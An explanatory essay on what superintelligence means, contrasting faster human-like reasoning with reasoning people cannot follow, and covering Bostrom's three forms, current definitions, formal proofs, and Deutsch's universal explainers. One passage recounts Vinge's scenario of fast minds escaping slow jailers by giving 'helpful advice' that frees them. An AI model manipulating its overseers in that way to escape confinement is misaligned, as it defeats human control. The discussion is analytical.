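# Faster human-like reasoning and reasoning humans cannot follow: two meanings of superintelligence

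## What does it mean for a machine to reason better than people?

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one yet. Several large AI companies say they aim to, and researchers, governments and campaigners disagree about whether anyone should try.

People use "superintelligence" to mean two different things. The first is faster human-like reasoning, in which the machine uses steps and ideas that people can learn, but works through them more quickly, makes fewer mistakes or runs many copies of itself at once. Someone who falls behind such a machine could in principle catch up by reading for long enough. The second is reasoning beyond human understanding, which capable people could not follow even with a good explanation, ample time and tools.

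Following an argument, in this sense, means grasping why its conclusion is correct, which takes more than checking that it is. Anyone can check that 101 times 9,901 makes 1,000,001 by doing the multiplication, without knowing where the two factors came from. Someone who follows the reasoning sees that 1,000,001 is 100³ + 1, and that x + 1 always divides x³ + 1. That person can restate the trick, spot a mistake in a copy of it, and use it on a new case (1,001 must divide 1,000,000,001, which is 1,000³ + 1).

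### Fast minds and different minds

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic early definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could in turn design even better ones. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The definition sets a level of achievement but doesn't specify how a machine must reach it. A machine might qualify by doing what clever people do in a millionth of the time, or by using methods no clever person would recognise.

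In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. He was arguing against the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and examine their output safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being held by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than running a human-equivalent mind at a higher speed, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say what. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would "add up to any human insight".

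The example of the sped-up dog illustrates that speed alone may never supply an ability that a mind lacks, but it gives no reason to think that any mind is to people as people are to dogs. People, unlike dogs, have writing and can carry out long procedures that they did not invent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) took up the example four years later in *Genius dogs*, a mailing-list post that asked whether a sped-up human brain or a sped-up dog's brain would be a superintelligence. He observed that an ordinary person with enough scratch paper could act as a universal Turing machine, a device that can run any program. Sandberg (1997) replied the next day and separated the ability to find good solutions from the ability to solve many problems in a given time. Speeding up a mind improves only the second ability, so an uploaded dog "will remain a dog, even if it lives for millennia". It is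 harder to say whether scratch paper puts all reasoning within a person's reach.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expanded the contrast to three forms of superintelligence. One of these, speed superintelligence, does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to think as the original did. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his description of an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed, which would need only seconds to get through a book and a single afternoon to produce a doctoral thesis.

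A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person would do 10,000 days of thinking, or a little over 27 years, in one day. It would do about nine years of thinking while its supervisor slept for eight hours. (Bostrom also has the fast mind watch a falling teacup for "several hours", though a fall from a height of a metre would last about 75 minutes.) A factor of 10,000 seems reasonable, judging by the speed of computer components. If Anyone Builds It, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, compares transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire at most about a hundred times. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one firing, one billion operations a second would equal a million firings, 10,000 times the neuron's rate. This compares only components, and nobody knows how many operations a thought takes.

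A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, over a wide range of work, far exceeds that of anything that exists today. An institute staffed by a million copies of one good researcher might be an example. Such a system does well on work that divides into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives a case where it does badly: ten people searching for one fact on the internet are only somewhat faster than one person, while one person running at ten times the speed is ten times faster. Bostrom was stricter about what counts in his 1998 article *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, and noted that you can't hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

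A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom compares its lead over people to the gap between people and other animals, and to the gap between people with a certain mental ability and people without it. For example, a person with face blindness gets little help from looking at a photograph for longer. Bostrom suspected early on that this form of superintelligence would matter most. In the short essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) guessed that better architectures and learning methods might matter more than speed or memory, but would be harder to predict.

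Speed and collective superintelligence are both versions of faster human-like reasoning. Quality superintelligence involves reasoning that people couldn't produce themselves, which is different from reasoning they couldn't understand. Understanding an idea is usually far easier than coming up with it. Very few people would ever have thought of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but a patient teacher can explain it to most teenagers in a quarter of an hour. A quality superintelligence might therefore make discoveries that no human would ever have made and still explain them perfectly well.

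Bostrom also claims that the three forms differ in what they can do directly, their "direct reach", but have the same "indirect reach", because each could in time build the others. A fast mind would have centuries of its own time to invent a better mind, a large collective could divide up the same research, and a cleverer mind could design faster hardware and copy itself. For the speed and collective forms, this assumes that human-style thinking is good enough to produce something better than itself, which Vinge's dog could not do. Current practice gives the assumption some support, since engineers already train systems whose inner workings they cannot describe, so making a better mind may not require understanding one. But then a fast human-like system could also build a successor it did not understand, and faster human-like reasoning might be a short stage.

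### What current definitions measure

Current definitions measure performance. The best known is a scale that researchers at Google DeepMind published for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is about as capable as a person at most mental tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes its levels. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one better than all humans. The scale rates narrow systems separately, and some have already reached the top level. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish. A general system at the top level is called "Artificial Superintelligence".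 According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the scale deliberately measures capability regardless of the process behind it.

A newer DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a much higher standard. It defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. The comparison is with tens of thousands of well-coordinated people working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and the machine must finish at least about ten times sooner. Speed alone might be enough to meet even this standard. In ten years, 20,000 experts put in 200,000 person-years of work. Twenty human-like minds running at 10,000 times human speed, Bostrom's figure, would put in the same amount in one year. They might still achieve less, since twenty minds may lack the variety of 20,000 experts, but a system could meet the definition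 without having any thought that people could not follow. Most of the advantages the paper lists for digital minds are also differences of amount, such as speed, memory, copying and the sharing of experience.

Campaigners against superintelligence define it in much the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses the looser phrase "most cognitive tasks". In the same release, the actor Stephen Fry, who signed the statement, says superintelligence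 would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. That may turn out to be true, but it isn't part of the definition. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) similarly calls superintelligence "by definition unpredictable by us" because it could perform feats that no group of people can. But being unable to predict something is different from being unable to follow it. A beginner at chess cannot predict a master's next move but, with help, can often see the point of it a minute later.

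The Decoder reports that OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when AI assists them". Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, shortens this to outperforming the smartest humans, leaving out the AI assistance. That omission matters because the people who would have to supervise such a system would have AI assistants, and under OpenAI's definition the system would outperform them too.

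None of these definitions covers whether people could understand the machine. The closest is an older one by the philosopher David Chalmers, collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). It requires AI to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Mice follow none of our reasoning, so Chalmers's definition seems to imply reasoning beyond human understanding, but nobody has proposed a way to measure this gap. Under any of the performance definitions, a company could truthfully announce that it had built a superintelligence, and the public would still not know whether it reasoned like a faster human or in ways people cannot follow.

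### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are enormously many goals and environments, being good at some often doesn't mean being good at others, and any formula that combines these abilities into one score has an equally plausible alternative that gives a different score. They call human patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, sometimes within the same subject.

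Their main example comes from programs that label images. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make such a program give an absurd label, and critics took this as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which indicated that the absurd labels follow a pattern, because the programs respond consistently to real features of the data that people cannot see. They conclude that one bizarre mistake does not show that a system lacks intelligence, just as a high score on an IQ test does not show that it has broad ability.

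The argument is a strong objection to statements like "this model is as smart as a graduate student", but a weaker one to the idea of superintelligence. If a system beat people at every task, it would rank higher under any weighting of the tasks, so nobody would need to agree on a scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply, in effect, that this will probably not happen, because people will keep some strengths for as long as their architecture differs from the machine's. They support this forecast with analogies to animals and to unusual human minds rather than with a measured trend.

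Reasoning can also be strange without being impossible to follow. Computers do arithmetic in binary, using only the digits 0 and 1, which looks alien to most people, yet a student can learn the method in an afternoon. Researchers disagree about how strange the insides of advanced systems will be. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, expects AI to form roughly human-like mental representations, because human experts already use the smallest set of cues that is sufficient and machine learning also aims for such a set. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whose view Genewein and colleagues discuss, leans toward the opposite conclusion. He argues that people have to compress what they know into compact ideas because they communicate slowly, and that machines that exchange data in bulk may never need to. Sotala's argument seems sound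 where attention is scarce, but a system with a vast working memory can use many more cues than an expert can. Genewein and colleagues observe that training on human writing appears to give models human ideas, at least to some degree, and leave open whether that is enough.

### Language models, reasoning traces and formal proofs

Today's AI systems are mostly language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. It contains billions or trillions of numbers, which training adjusts slightly whenever a prediction is wrong. To write, the model predicts a fragment of a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. Once the model can predict text, developers train it further by rewarding good results, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or code that passes its tests.

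A current model usually writes out some working before it answers, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought. Everything the model writes becomes input for its next prediction, so the trace serves as scratch paper, and a longer trace lets the model use more computation on a hard problem. A trace often reads like someone thinking aloud, but between fragments the model does a great deal of arithmetic that never appears as words. An explanation is an account that the model or a person prepares for a human audience, and it may differ from both the trace and the arithmetic.

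A formal proof is a mathematical proof written so that a computer can check every step. Ordinary proofs skip many steps. To show that two even numbers add up to an even number, a mathematician writes the numbers as 2a and 2b and notes that their sum is 2(a + b). A formal version also has to define "even", give a + b as the number whose double is the sum, and cite the law of arithmetic that lets 2a + 2b become 2(a + b). Mathematicians and AI companies most often write formal proofs in Lean, a language that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. A small program at Lean's core accepts a step only if it obeys fixed logical rules, whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. People still have to read the opening statement to make sure that it expresses the theorem they care about, because Lean can also certify a proof of the wrong theorem, but they don't have to read the rest.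 Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of AI-written mathematics in 2026 that ran to hundreds of manuscripts, many of them in Lean, and a computer can check proofs like these before anyone has followed them.

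## What counts as failing to follow an explanation?

A computer can certify a proof that nobody has followed. "People understand this result" could therefore mean that they accept it on trust, can check each step, grasp the argument as a whole, or can extend it to something new.

Following an argument requires grasping why its conclusion holds or being able to extend the idea, not just trusting the conclusion or checking the proof. For example, the sum of the odd numbers from 1 is always a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One pupil might accept this on trust because the teacher said so. Another might check a proof. After the first n odd numbers comes 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so each new odd number turns one square into the next. That pupil knows the result is correct but may still find it a strange coincidence. Drawing a square of n rows of n dots and making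 it one dot bigger each way helps a pupil grasp why the result holds. The bigger square needs a new row of n dots, a new column of n dots and one dot for the corner, which is 2n + 1 in all. A pupil who can extend the idea will try it on a cube. The layers that enlarge a single dot into bigger and bigger cubes contain 7, 19 and 37 dots, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 should equal 4³, and it does (64).

These achievements used to come together, because whoever found a proof usually understood it. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that they are starting to happen separately. Tao begins with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and finds it insufficient. Someone also has to verify the solutions and explain them clearly, and other mathematicians have to digest them and build them into the theory of the field. In August Tao thought there might soon be a verified proof of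 a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that by late November an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, had passed every computer check, while a guide for human readers still had large gaps.

Accepting a result on trust can be sensible. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "direct grasp" from "warranted deference". A manager who defers can't reconstruct some part of the case for releasing an AI system, but knows what role that part plays and has good reasons to trust the people who produced it. Nearly everyone trusts aircraft engines this way. But warranted deference assumes that somebody has grasped the part the manager can't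 reconstruct. If nobody has, the manager has only the machine's checks to rely on.

### Who is reading, for how long and with what help

The claim that people cannot follow an argument has no definite meaning until we specify which people, and the right choice depends on what the argument is for. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses whether a superintelligence could legitimately hold political authority. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that the reasons for using political power must be accessible to all citizens. The relevant reader there is an ordinary adult, so a constitution that only thirty people could follow would not meet Rawls's requirement. For a new theorem, the relevant reader is a specialist with years of training, and mathematicians will be satisfied if thirty such specialists follow the proof.

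The time allowed matters just as much. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) predicts proofs that are "not merely unread but unreadable", too alien, too full of separate cases and too tangled for any mind to fathom "in a single human life". More time would not necessarily overcome all of these obstacles. A proof with a million easy cases would take more than one lifetime to read, but it might contain no idea that a reader would find difficult. If the structure were alien, a reader might not understand it even with ten lifetimes.

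Whether a reader can follow an argument depends partly on how it is explained and which tools the reader may use. A bad explanation can make an easy argument impossible to follow, and Tao finds that AI-written mathematics often spends too long on trivial steps and too little on the new idea. It can also be too polished. Human authors leave traces of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which help the reader see where to slow down. Without them, a proof may be hard to learn from even if it is easy to read. Paper, diagrams and calculators seem like fair tools to allow, but a reader who checks each step in Lean learns whether it is valid without learning why.

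The argument also has to be correct, since nobody can follow a proof that doesn't work. In 2012 the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers claiming to prove the abc conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts the dispute that followed. In 2018 the mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap that they thought no small change could repair. Mochizuki rejected their reading, and a journal published the papers in 2021, but mathematicians still do not generally accept the proof. Nobody has formalised it, and without a formal proof to settle the question, an outsider can't tell whether the critics failed to follow a correct argument or found a real gap in an incorrect one.

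### Four causes of failure

A capable person might be unable to follow a correct argument because it is too long, because they lack the background or concepts it requires, or because it exceeds a limit of the human mind.

Length is the easiest obstacle to quantify. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of the written-out proof as 60,000 pages. One person reading 10 pages a day, 250 days a year, would need 24 years to finish it. Twenty-four readers could finish in one year by taking 2,500 pages each. If they also compared notes wherever one part relies on another, they would have checked the whole proof, but none of them would have followed all of it.

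The readers could spend a second year on the proof, with each of them condensing 2,500 pages to 100. The summaries would total 2,400 pages, which one person can read in 240 days. If they only list what each part proves, the reader can confirm that the parts fit together. To follow the argument, the reader also needs the main reasons, which may not fit into 100 pages. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) notes that the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wanted proofs to be surveyable, which he linked to people's ability to reproduce a proof and recognise it as the same one. In the first year, the readers could pass that test only as a team.

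A reader is missing background when they lack knowledge that other people already have. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines people of the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They might think of bringing in cold water from the river. If a visitor showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, without explaining or demonstrating one, they would have no reason to think it would work.

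They could learn, though. People in hot countries already kept water cool in porous clay jars, so a teacher could begin with the fact that evaporating water takes heat from whatever it touches. An air conditioner lets a liquid evaporate indoors, where it takes up heat, then pumps the vapour outside and squeezes it until it turns back into liquid and releases the heat. The electric motor would take longer to explain. *Strong uncontainability*, the source of the tenth-century story, mentions the same two gaps: the link between pressure and temperature, and how electricity can drive a compressor.

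Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in some area when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can do. On the board, a chess program is uncontainable for a beginner, but the beginner can be sure it won't knock the pieces over. An agent can be uncontainable without being cleverer than people, because it might just search options they rarely consider. *Strong* cognitive uncontainability also requires that the agent know facts people lack and use them to form plans that people would not recognise in advance as likely to succeed.

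Strong uncontainability would be a serious problem for anyone who had to approve a machine's plan before it ran. But it concerns what people can recognise *before* anyone explains the missing facts, and a few lessons would explain the air conditioner. A system could be strongly uncontainable and still reason in ways that people can learn. *Strong uncontainability* separately raises the harder, open question of whether a superintelligence would have powers that nobody could explain even to people who had seen them at work, and compares this to a chimpanzee looking at an air conditioner.

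Missing concepts differ from missing background because nobody can teach them yet. When Gerolamo Cardano published a method for solving cubic equations in 1545, he gave separate rules for thirteen types of equation because he would not allow negative coefficients. He treated "a cube plus some things equals a number" and "a cube equals some things plus a number" as different problems. Once mathematicians accepted negative numbers and zero as coefficients, they could write all thirteen types as one equation. A reader in 1545 could not have learned this simplification from existing books, because nobody had invented it yet.

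Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, proposes measuring how comprehensible a proof is by its size relative to a shared library of known concepts. A proof can use an idea from the library without the idea's definition adding to its size. Defining a recurring pattern once and then using its name also shortens the proof. An AI system that never introduces such definitions will write a proof much longer than it needs to be, so a proof that seems too long may be missing useful concepts. Letovsky acknowledges that size can't be the only measure. The algebraic proof about odd numbers, for example, is shorter than the description of the dots but explains less.

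The remaining cause would be a limit of the human mind itself. Rost's contrast is between a difficult 200-page court ruling, which a diligent reader can in principle work through, and reasoning that goes beyond anything a human mind can follow. Only this kind of failure is permanent. A reader can take a course to fill in background, somebody may invent the missing concept next year, and a better version may cut 60,000 pages to 2,500, which is one year's reading. (An argument might have no shorter version and be too long for any life. The obstacle would then be how long people live, and a person who lived longer could get past it.)

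Limits of the mind are easier to suspect than to establish. For example, nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, and perhaps nobody ever will, but students can still understand a good deal about it through algebra. They learn that each added dimension doubles the number of corners, from 4 for a square to 8 for a cube and 16 for the four-dimensional version, and they can go on to work out its edges and faces.

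### How a system reasons and what people can follow

Whether a system reasons like a person and whether people can follow what it produces are separate questions. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | People can follow the output | People cannot follow the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The system reasons much as people do** | A textbook-style proof, finished in seconds instead of days | 60,000 pages of ordinary steps, for one reader with ten years to spare |
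| **The system reasons in a different way** | A design found by testing billions of candidates, with a short account of why it works | Ideas that no amount of teaching could convey (no agreed example) |

Human-like reasoning can produce a proof that nobody has followed in full, even without machines. The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. Fukui notes that no referee ever read all of it. Each author reasoned as humans do, but together they produced too much for a referee to read.

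There is also some evidence that AI systems can prove things differently from people and still write proofs that people can read. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek geometry textbook. Euclid builds each proposition on earlier ones, so the paper examines which earlier results each proof used and whether separate attempts and different models made the same choices. It concludes that AI has a distinctive style. The difference is modest, since choosing unusual earlier results to build on is far from having thoughts no person could have, and someone who knows Euclid has the background to work through the proofs.

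The output alone is therefore poor evidence about the reasoning. A company may show the public a clear explanation even if its system doesn't think like a person, and an output may be unreadable just because it is long or badly written, rather than because the system thinks in some superhuman way.

### Humphreys on epistemic opacity

Philosophers studied a version of this problem in computer simulations long before AI systems wrote proofs. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gave the standard definition of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all the elements of the process that matter for justifying its result. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to ever know them all. Humphreys also points out that people differ over which elements matter, since a step that one mathematician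 needs to see may be too trivial for another to mention.

Essential opacity covers much more than reasoning beyond human understanding. Humphreys applies the term to simulations because their calculations are so fast and complex that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them. Yet each operation may be as simple as an addition. A person doing one addition a second would need about 95 years to repeat the three billion that a processor can do in one second. A process can therefore be essentially opaque just because it is long.

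The main reply is that Humphreys's definition leaves out understanding. Beisbart (2021) agrees that simulations involve too many computations for anyone to check by hand, but thinks opacity involves more than that. He proposes defining it as a method's disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. This seems right, because the pupil who had checked the algebra about odd numbers knew every step that mattered, so nothing was opaque in Humphreys's sense, but still didn't see why the total was always a square.

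The definition may also require too much. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) observes that human minds are often opaque in this sense to each other, and even to themselves, because people can't access many of their own brain processes. A doctor can't list the brain events behind a diagnosis, but can usually give reasons for it that a colleague can follow and dispute. If following an explanation required access to the process that produced it, people couldn't follow each other's explanations. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* argues that opacity comes in degrees, which suggests measuring how much of an argument people can follow instead of classifying it as either followable or not.

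### A teaching test

One way to measure whether people can follow an argument is to teach it to them, then ask them to restate it, find an error planted in a copy of it, and solve a new case. Examiners compare the results of groups that had different amounts of teaching. Researchers have run similar experiments with concepts taken from game-playing programs.

Restating is the weakest of the three tasks, since a good memory may be enough. It works better if learners have to use their own words and answer questions. Barrett and colleagues propose tests for people who decide whether to deploy AI systems. In one, decision-makers turn part of a formal safety argument into a coherent story and defend it without automated help. In another, they are given a plausible but flawed piece of AI output. The team hasn't yet tried these tests on anyone.

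The planted error matters because people often think they follow an argument when they don't. Fukui, a psychiatrist, wrote sixty pages to prove that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. (In a magic square every row, column and diagonal has the same sum.) On a reviewer's advice Fukui rebuilt the argument in Lean, which exposed a gap. The manuscript had shown that certain formulas were not squares *as formulas*, but it needed to show that they never produce a square number. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. If an author can miss this in his own proof, a learner's feeling of having understood is weak evidence of understanding. Errors like this are good to plant because the damaged proof still reads smoothly. Teachers have built similar tests for students. *Assessing ITP Students' Validating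 Ability* (Fagan, 2019) describes a multiple-choice test based on a list of common faults in proofs.

For the new case, the examiners need a problem that learners can't solve from the conclusion alone. For example, knowing that odd numbers add up to squares doesn't show learners how to split a cube into layers, but the picture of the dots does. Learners also shouldn't have Lean or an AI assistant during the test, because the examiners would then be measuring what the software can do.

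Suppose examiners plant one error in an argument of twenty steps, so that someone guessing would find it 5% of the time. If learners find it 10% of the time after 10 hours of teaching, 35% after 40 hours and 70% after 160 hours, the argument is hard but people can learn to follow it. The case is harder to classify if the score starts at 10% after 10 hours and gains only five percentage points each time the teaching doubles. Reaching 80% would then take fourteen doublings, or 163,840 hours. That is about 82 years of full-time study, so the learners would keep improving but none would live long enough to follow the argument.

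Scores that stay at 5% however long the lessons last would suggest a limit of the mind, but the cause could also be a bad teacher or a concept nobody has found yet. Sixteenth-century students of the cubic, for example, would probably have kept needing thirteen rules however many hours Cardano taught them. The examiners would therefore have to try other teachers, explanations and learners. If even one group learned to do well, that would show that people can follow the argument. Repeated failure would make a limit more likely without proving it.

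## Could a person follow any reasoning, given enough time?

Some people think that no limit of the mind could permanently keep a person from following an argument, because a person with a pencil can go through any reasoning there is. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation.
2. All reasoning is computation.
3. Therefore, a person with enough paper and time can go through any reasoning.

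The first premise is nearly true by definition. In 1936 Alan Turing defined computation by describing what a clerk does with pencil and paper. The clerk looks at a symbol, consults a fixed list of rules, writes a symbol, moves one square along and repeats. Turing showed that a single list of rules can carry out any other list, as long as a description of the other list is first written on the paper. Mathematicians later found such a list with only 22 rules, which a patient ten-year-old could apply.

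An AI system is a program running on a computer, so a clerk could carry out every step it takes to reach a conclusion. Philosophers dispute the second premise for human minds, but that hardly matters here.

A language model that contains 100 billion numbers does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each fragment of a word. At one operation a second, day and night, the clerk would need about 6,300 years per fragment. The argument allows for this, since it assumes "enough" time. But the clerk might finish the calculation without understanding any of it, which is a more serious problem for the argument.

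### Carrying out steps without grasping them

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with an English rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes, copies out other shapes as the rulebook directs, and passes them back. If the rulebook is good enough, the answers read like a native speaker's, yet the person doesn't understand a word of them.

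Searle used this "Chinese room" to argue that running a program is never enough for understanding. Critics replied that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole room, rulebook included, might understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree, but both sides accept that the person doesn't understand Chinese. The clerk is in the same position, so someone who works through a superintelligence's reasoning by hand might not understand it, even if the superintelligence understands it perfectly.

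Ordinary arithmetic has the same gap. To find the last digit of 7¹⁰⁰⁰, one person could start with 7, multiply by 7 999 times, and see that the result ends in 1. A second person might notice that 7⁴ is 2,401, which ends in 1, and that any product of numbers ending in 1 also ends in 1. Since 7¹⁰⁰⁰ is the product of 250 copies of 7⁴, it must end in 1. The second person does almost none of the computation, but only they know why the last digit is 1.

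A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, imagines teaching the rules of Boolean logic (how to combine "true" and "false") to his kindergarten self. The child could then perform every operation a computer can. But he would have no idea why he was doing them, and if he forgot a rule he couldn't work it out again.

The argument's conclusion is therefore true if "go through" means carrying out the steps. To show that people can *follow* any reasoning, the argument also needs the premise that someone who can carry out the steps can learn why they work.

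### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, defends something close to that premise in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that has an explanation. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee.

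Deutsch replies to Rees that if human brains fall short in speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they fall short in some other way, which no amount of automation could fix, Deutsch argues that Rees is claiming part of the world can't be explained. Deutsch calls that claim "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

The second half of this reply is weak, because a thing can have a natural explanation that some minds can't understand. Dogs will never understand prime numbers, but that doesn't make prime numbers supernatural. Deutsch's stronger objection is that such limits are arbitrary, since anyone can invent a realm that only superhumans understand. That is a good reason not to believe in any particular limit without evidence, but it doesn't show that there are none. He has also made the claim in a weaker form. Scientific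 American's *Is Science Infinite?* quotes him as thinking that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery", which allows for permanent mysteries that aren't worth understanding.

In *David Deutsch*, an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel pressed Deutsch on the first half. Deutsch said that brains can already run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that people could use any faster computer to speed up their own thinking. If mathematical insight turned out to need some special part of the brain, he said, an artificial device could send the same signals. He attributed all other differences between minds to software. Some of these differences may be inborn, but he thinks people can change even those.

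Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults in one literacy survey could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could all learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, except for people with brain damage, though they might have to absorb much of a new culture first. He gave the example of relatives who had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Patel thought inherited differences in the brain explained more, since identical twins raised apart get very similar IQ scores. Deutsch answered that the similarity could come from some unmeasured aspect of how adults treat such children. The twin studies don't settle the matter, because they measure how people score after ordinary schooling, not what they could learn with unlimited teaching.

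A more basic problem is that a person can't be reprogrammed like a computer, which can run any program because someone can erase its memory and write in a new one. People learn from lessons, which have to build on whatever is already in their heads, and another commenter in the online discussion suggests that something fixed in the brain might constrain them permanently. A brain might therefore be able to *run* every program but not *learn* every program by being taught. Deutsch also separates capacity from knowledge. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he says that a universal machine can be programmed to speak any language but "doesn't come with that built in", so someone has to create the knowledge. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the other guest, added that what is possible with unlimited time and computing power may be out of reach in practice.

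### Is there a level above language?

Some people who write about superintelligence online also support Deutsch's conclusion. They say there was a jump somewhere between honeybees and humans, when language and symbols turned an animal that could learn certain things into one that could learn anything. Since nothing is more general than that, they argue, there can't be a second jump, and a superintelligence would differ from people only in degree.

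Computer science has an example of such a jump. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can't check whether every opening bracket in a long formula has a closing one, because if the brackets nest deeply enough, it runs out of states. If it also has unlimited paper and the right rules, it can check any formula and run any other program. More paper or a second pencil would make it faster but wouldn't let it compute anything new. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, suggest that animals may have rigid limits, like an adding machine, while people can keep extending their thinking, much as a universal computer can take on new tasks.

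The analogy makes a second jump less likely but doesn't rule it out. Nobody has defined what a mind can understand as exactly as computer scientists have defined which problems a machine can solve, and no theorem shows that no mind could understand more than a human can. Even if people are universal learners, they could be very poor ones. Our ancestors started building civilisations almost as soon, on an evolutionary timescale, as some of them were clever enough to, so humans may be close to the least intelligent creatures that could do it.

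### How much a person can hold in mind

People can keep little in mind at once, which is one reason to think they are poor universal learners. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items in what psychologists now call working memory. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the true figure is closer to four, once experimenters stop people from rehearsing or grouping the items.

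Grouping, which psychologists call chunking, greatly increases how much a person can hold in mind. Most people can't repeat the digits 106617891969 after hearing them once. But someone who recognises the dates of the Battle of Hastings, the French Revolution and the first Moon landing has only three things to remember. A chunk is any group that a person already knows well enough to treat as a single item, so its size depends on what the person has learned.

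In 1980, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported that a student went from repeating 7 digits to repeating 79 over about 230 hours of practice. He was a keen runner and turned groups of digits into race times. When the researchers switched to letters, he managed about six. He had learned many chunks for digits, but his working memory was no bigger than before.

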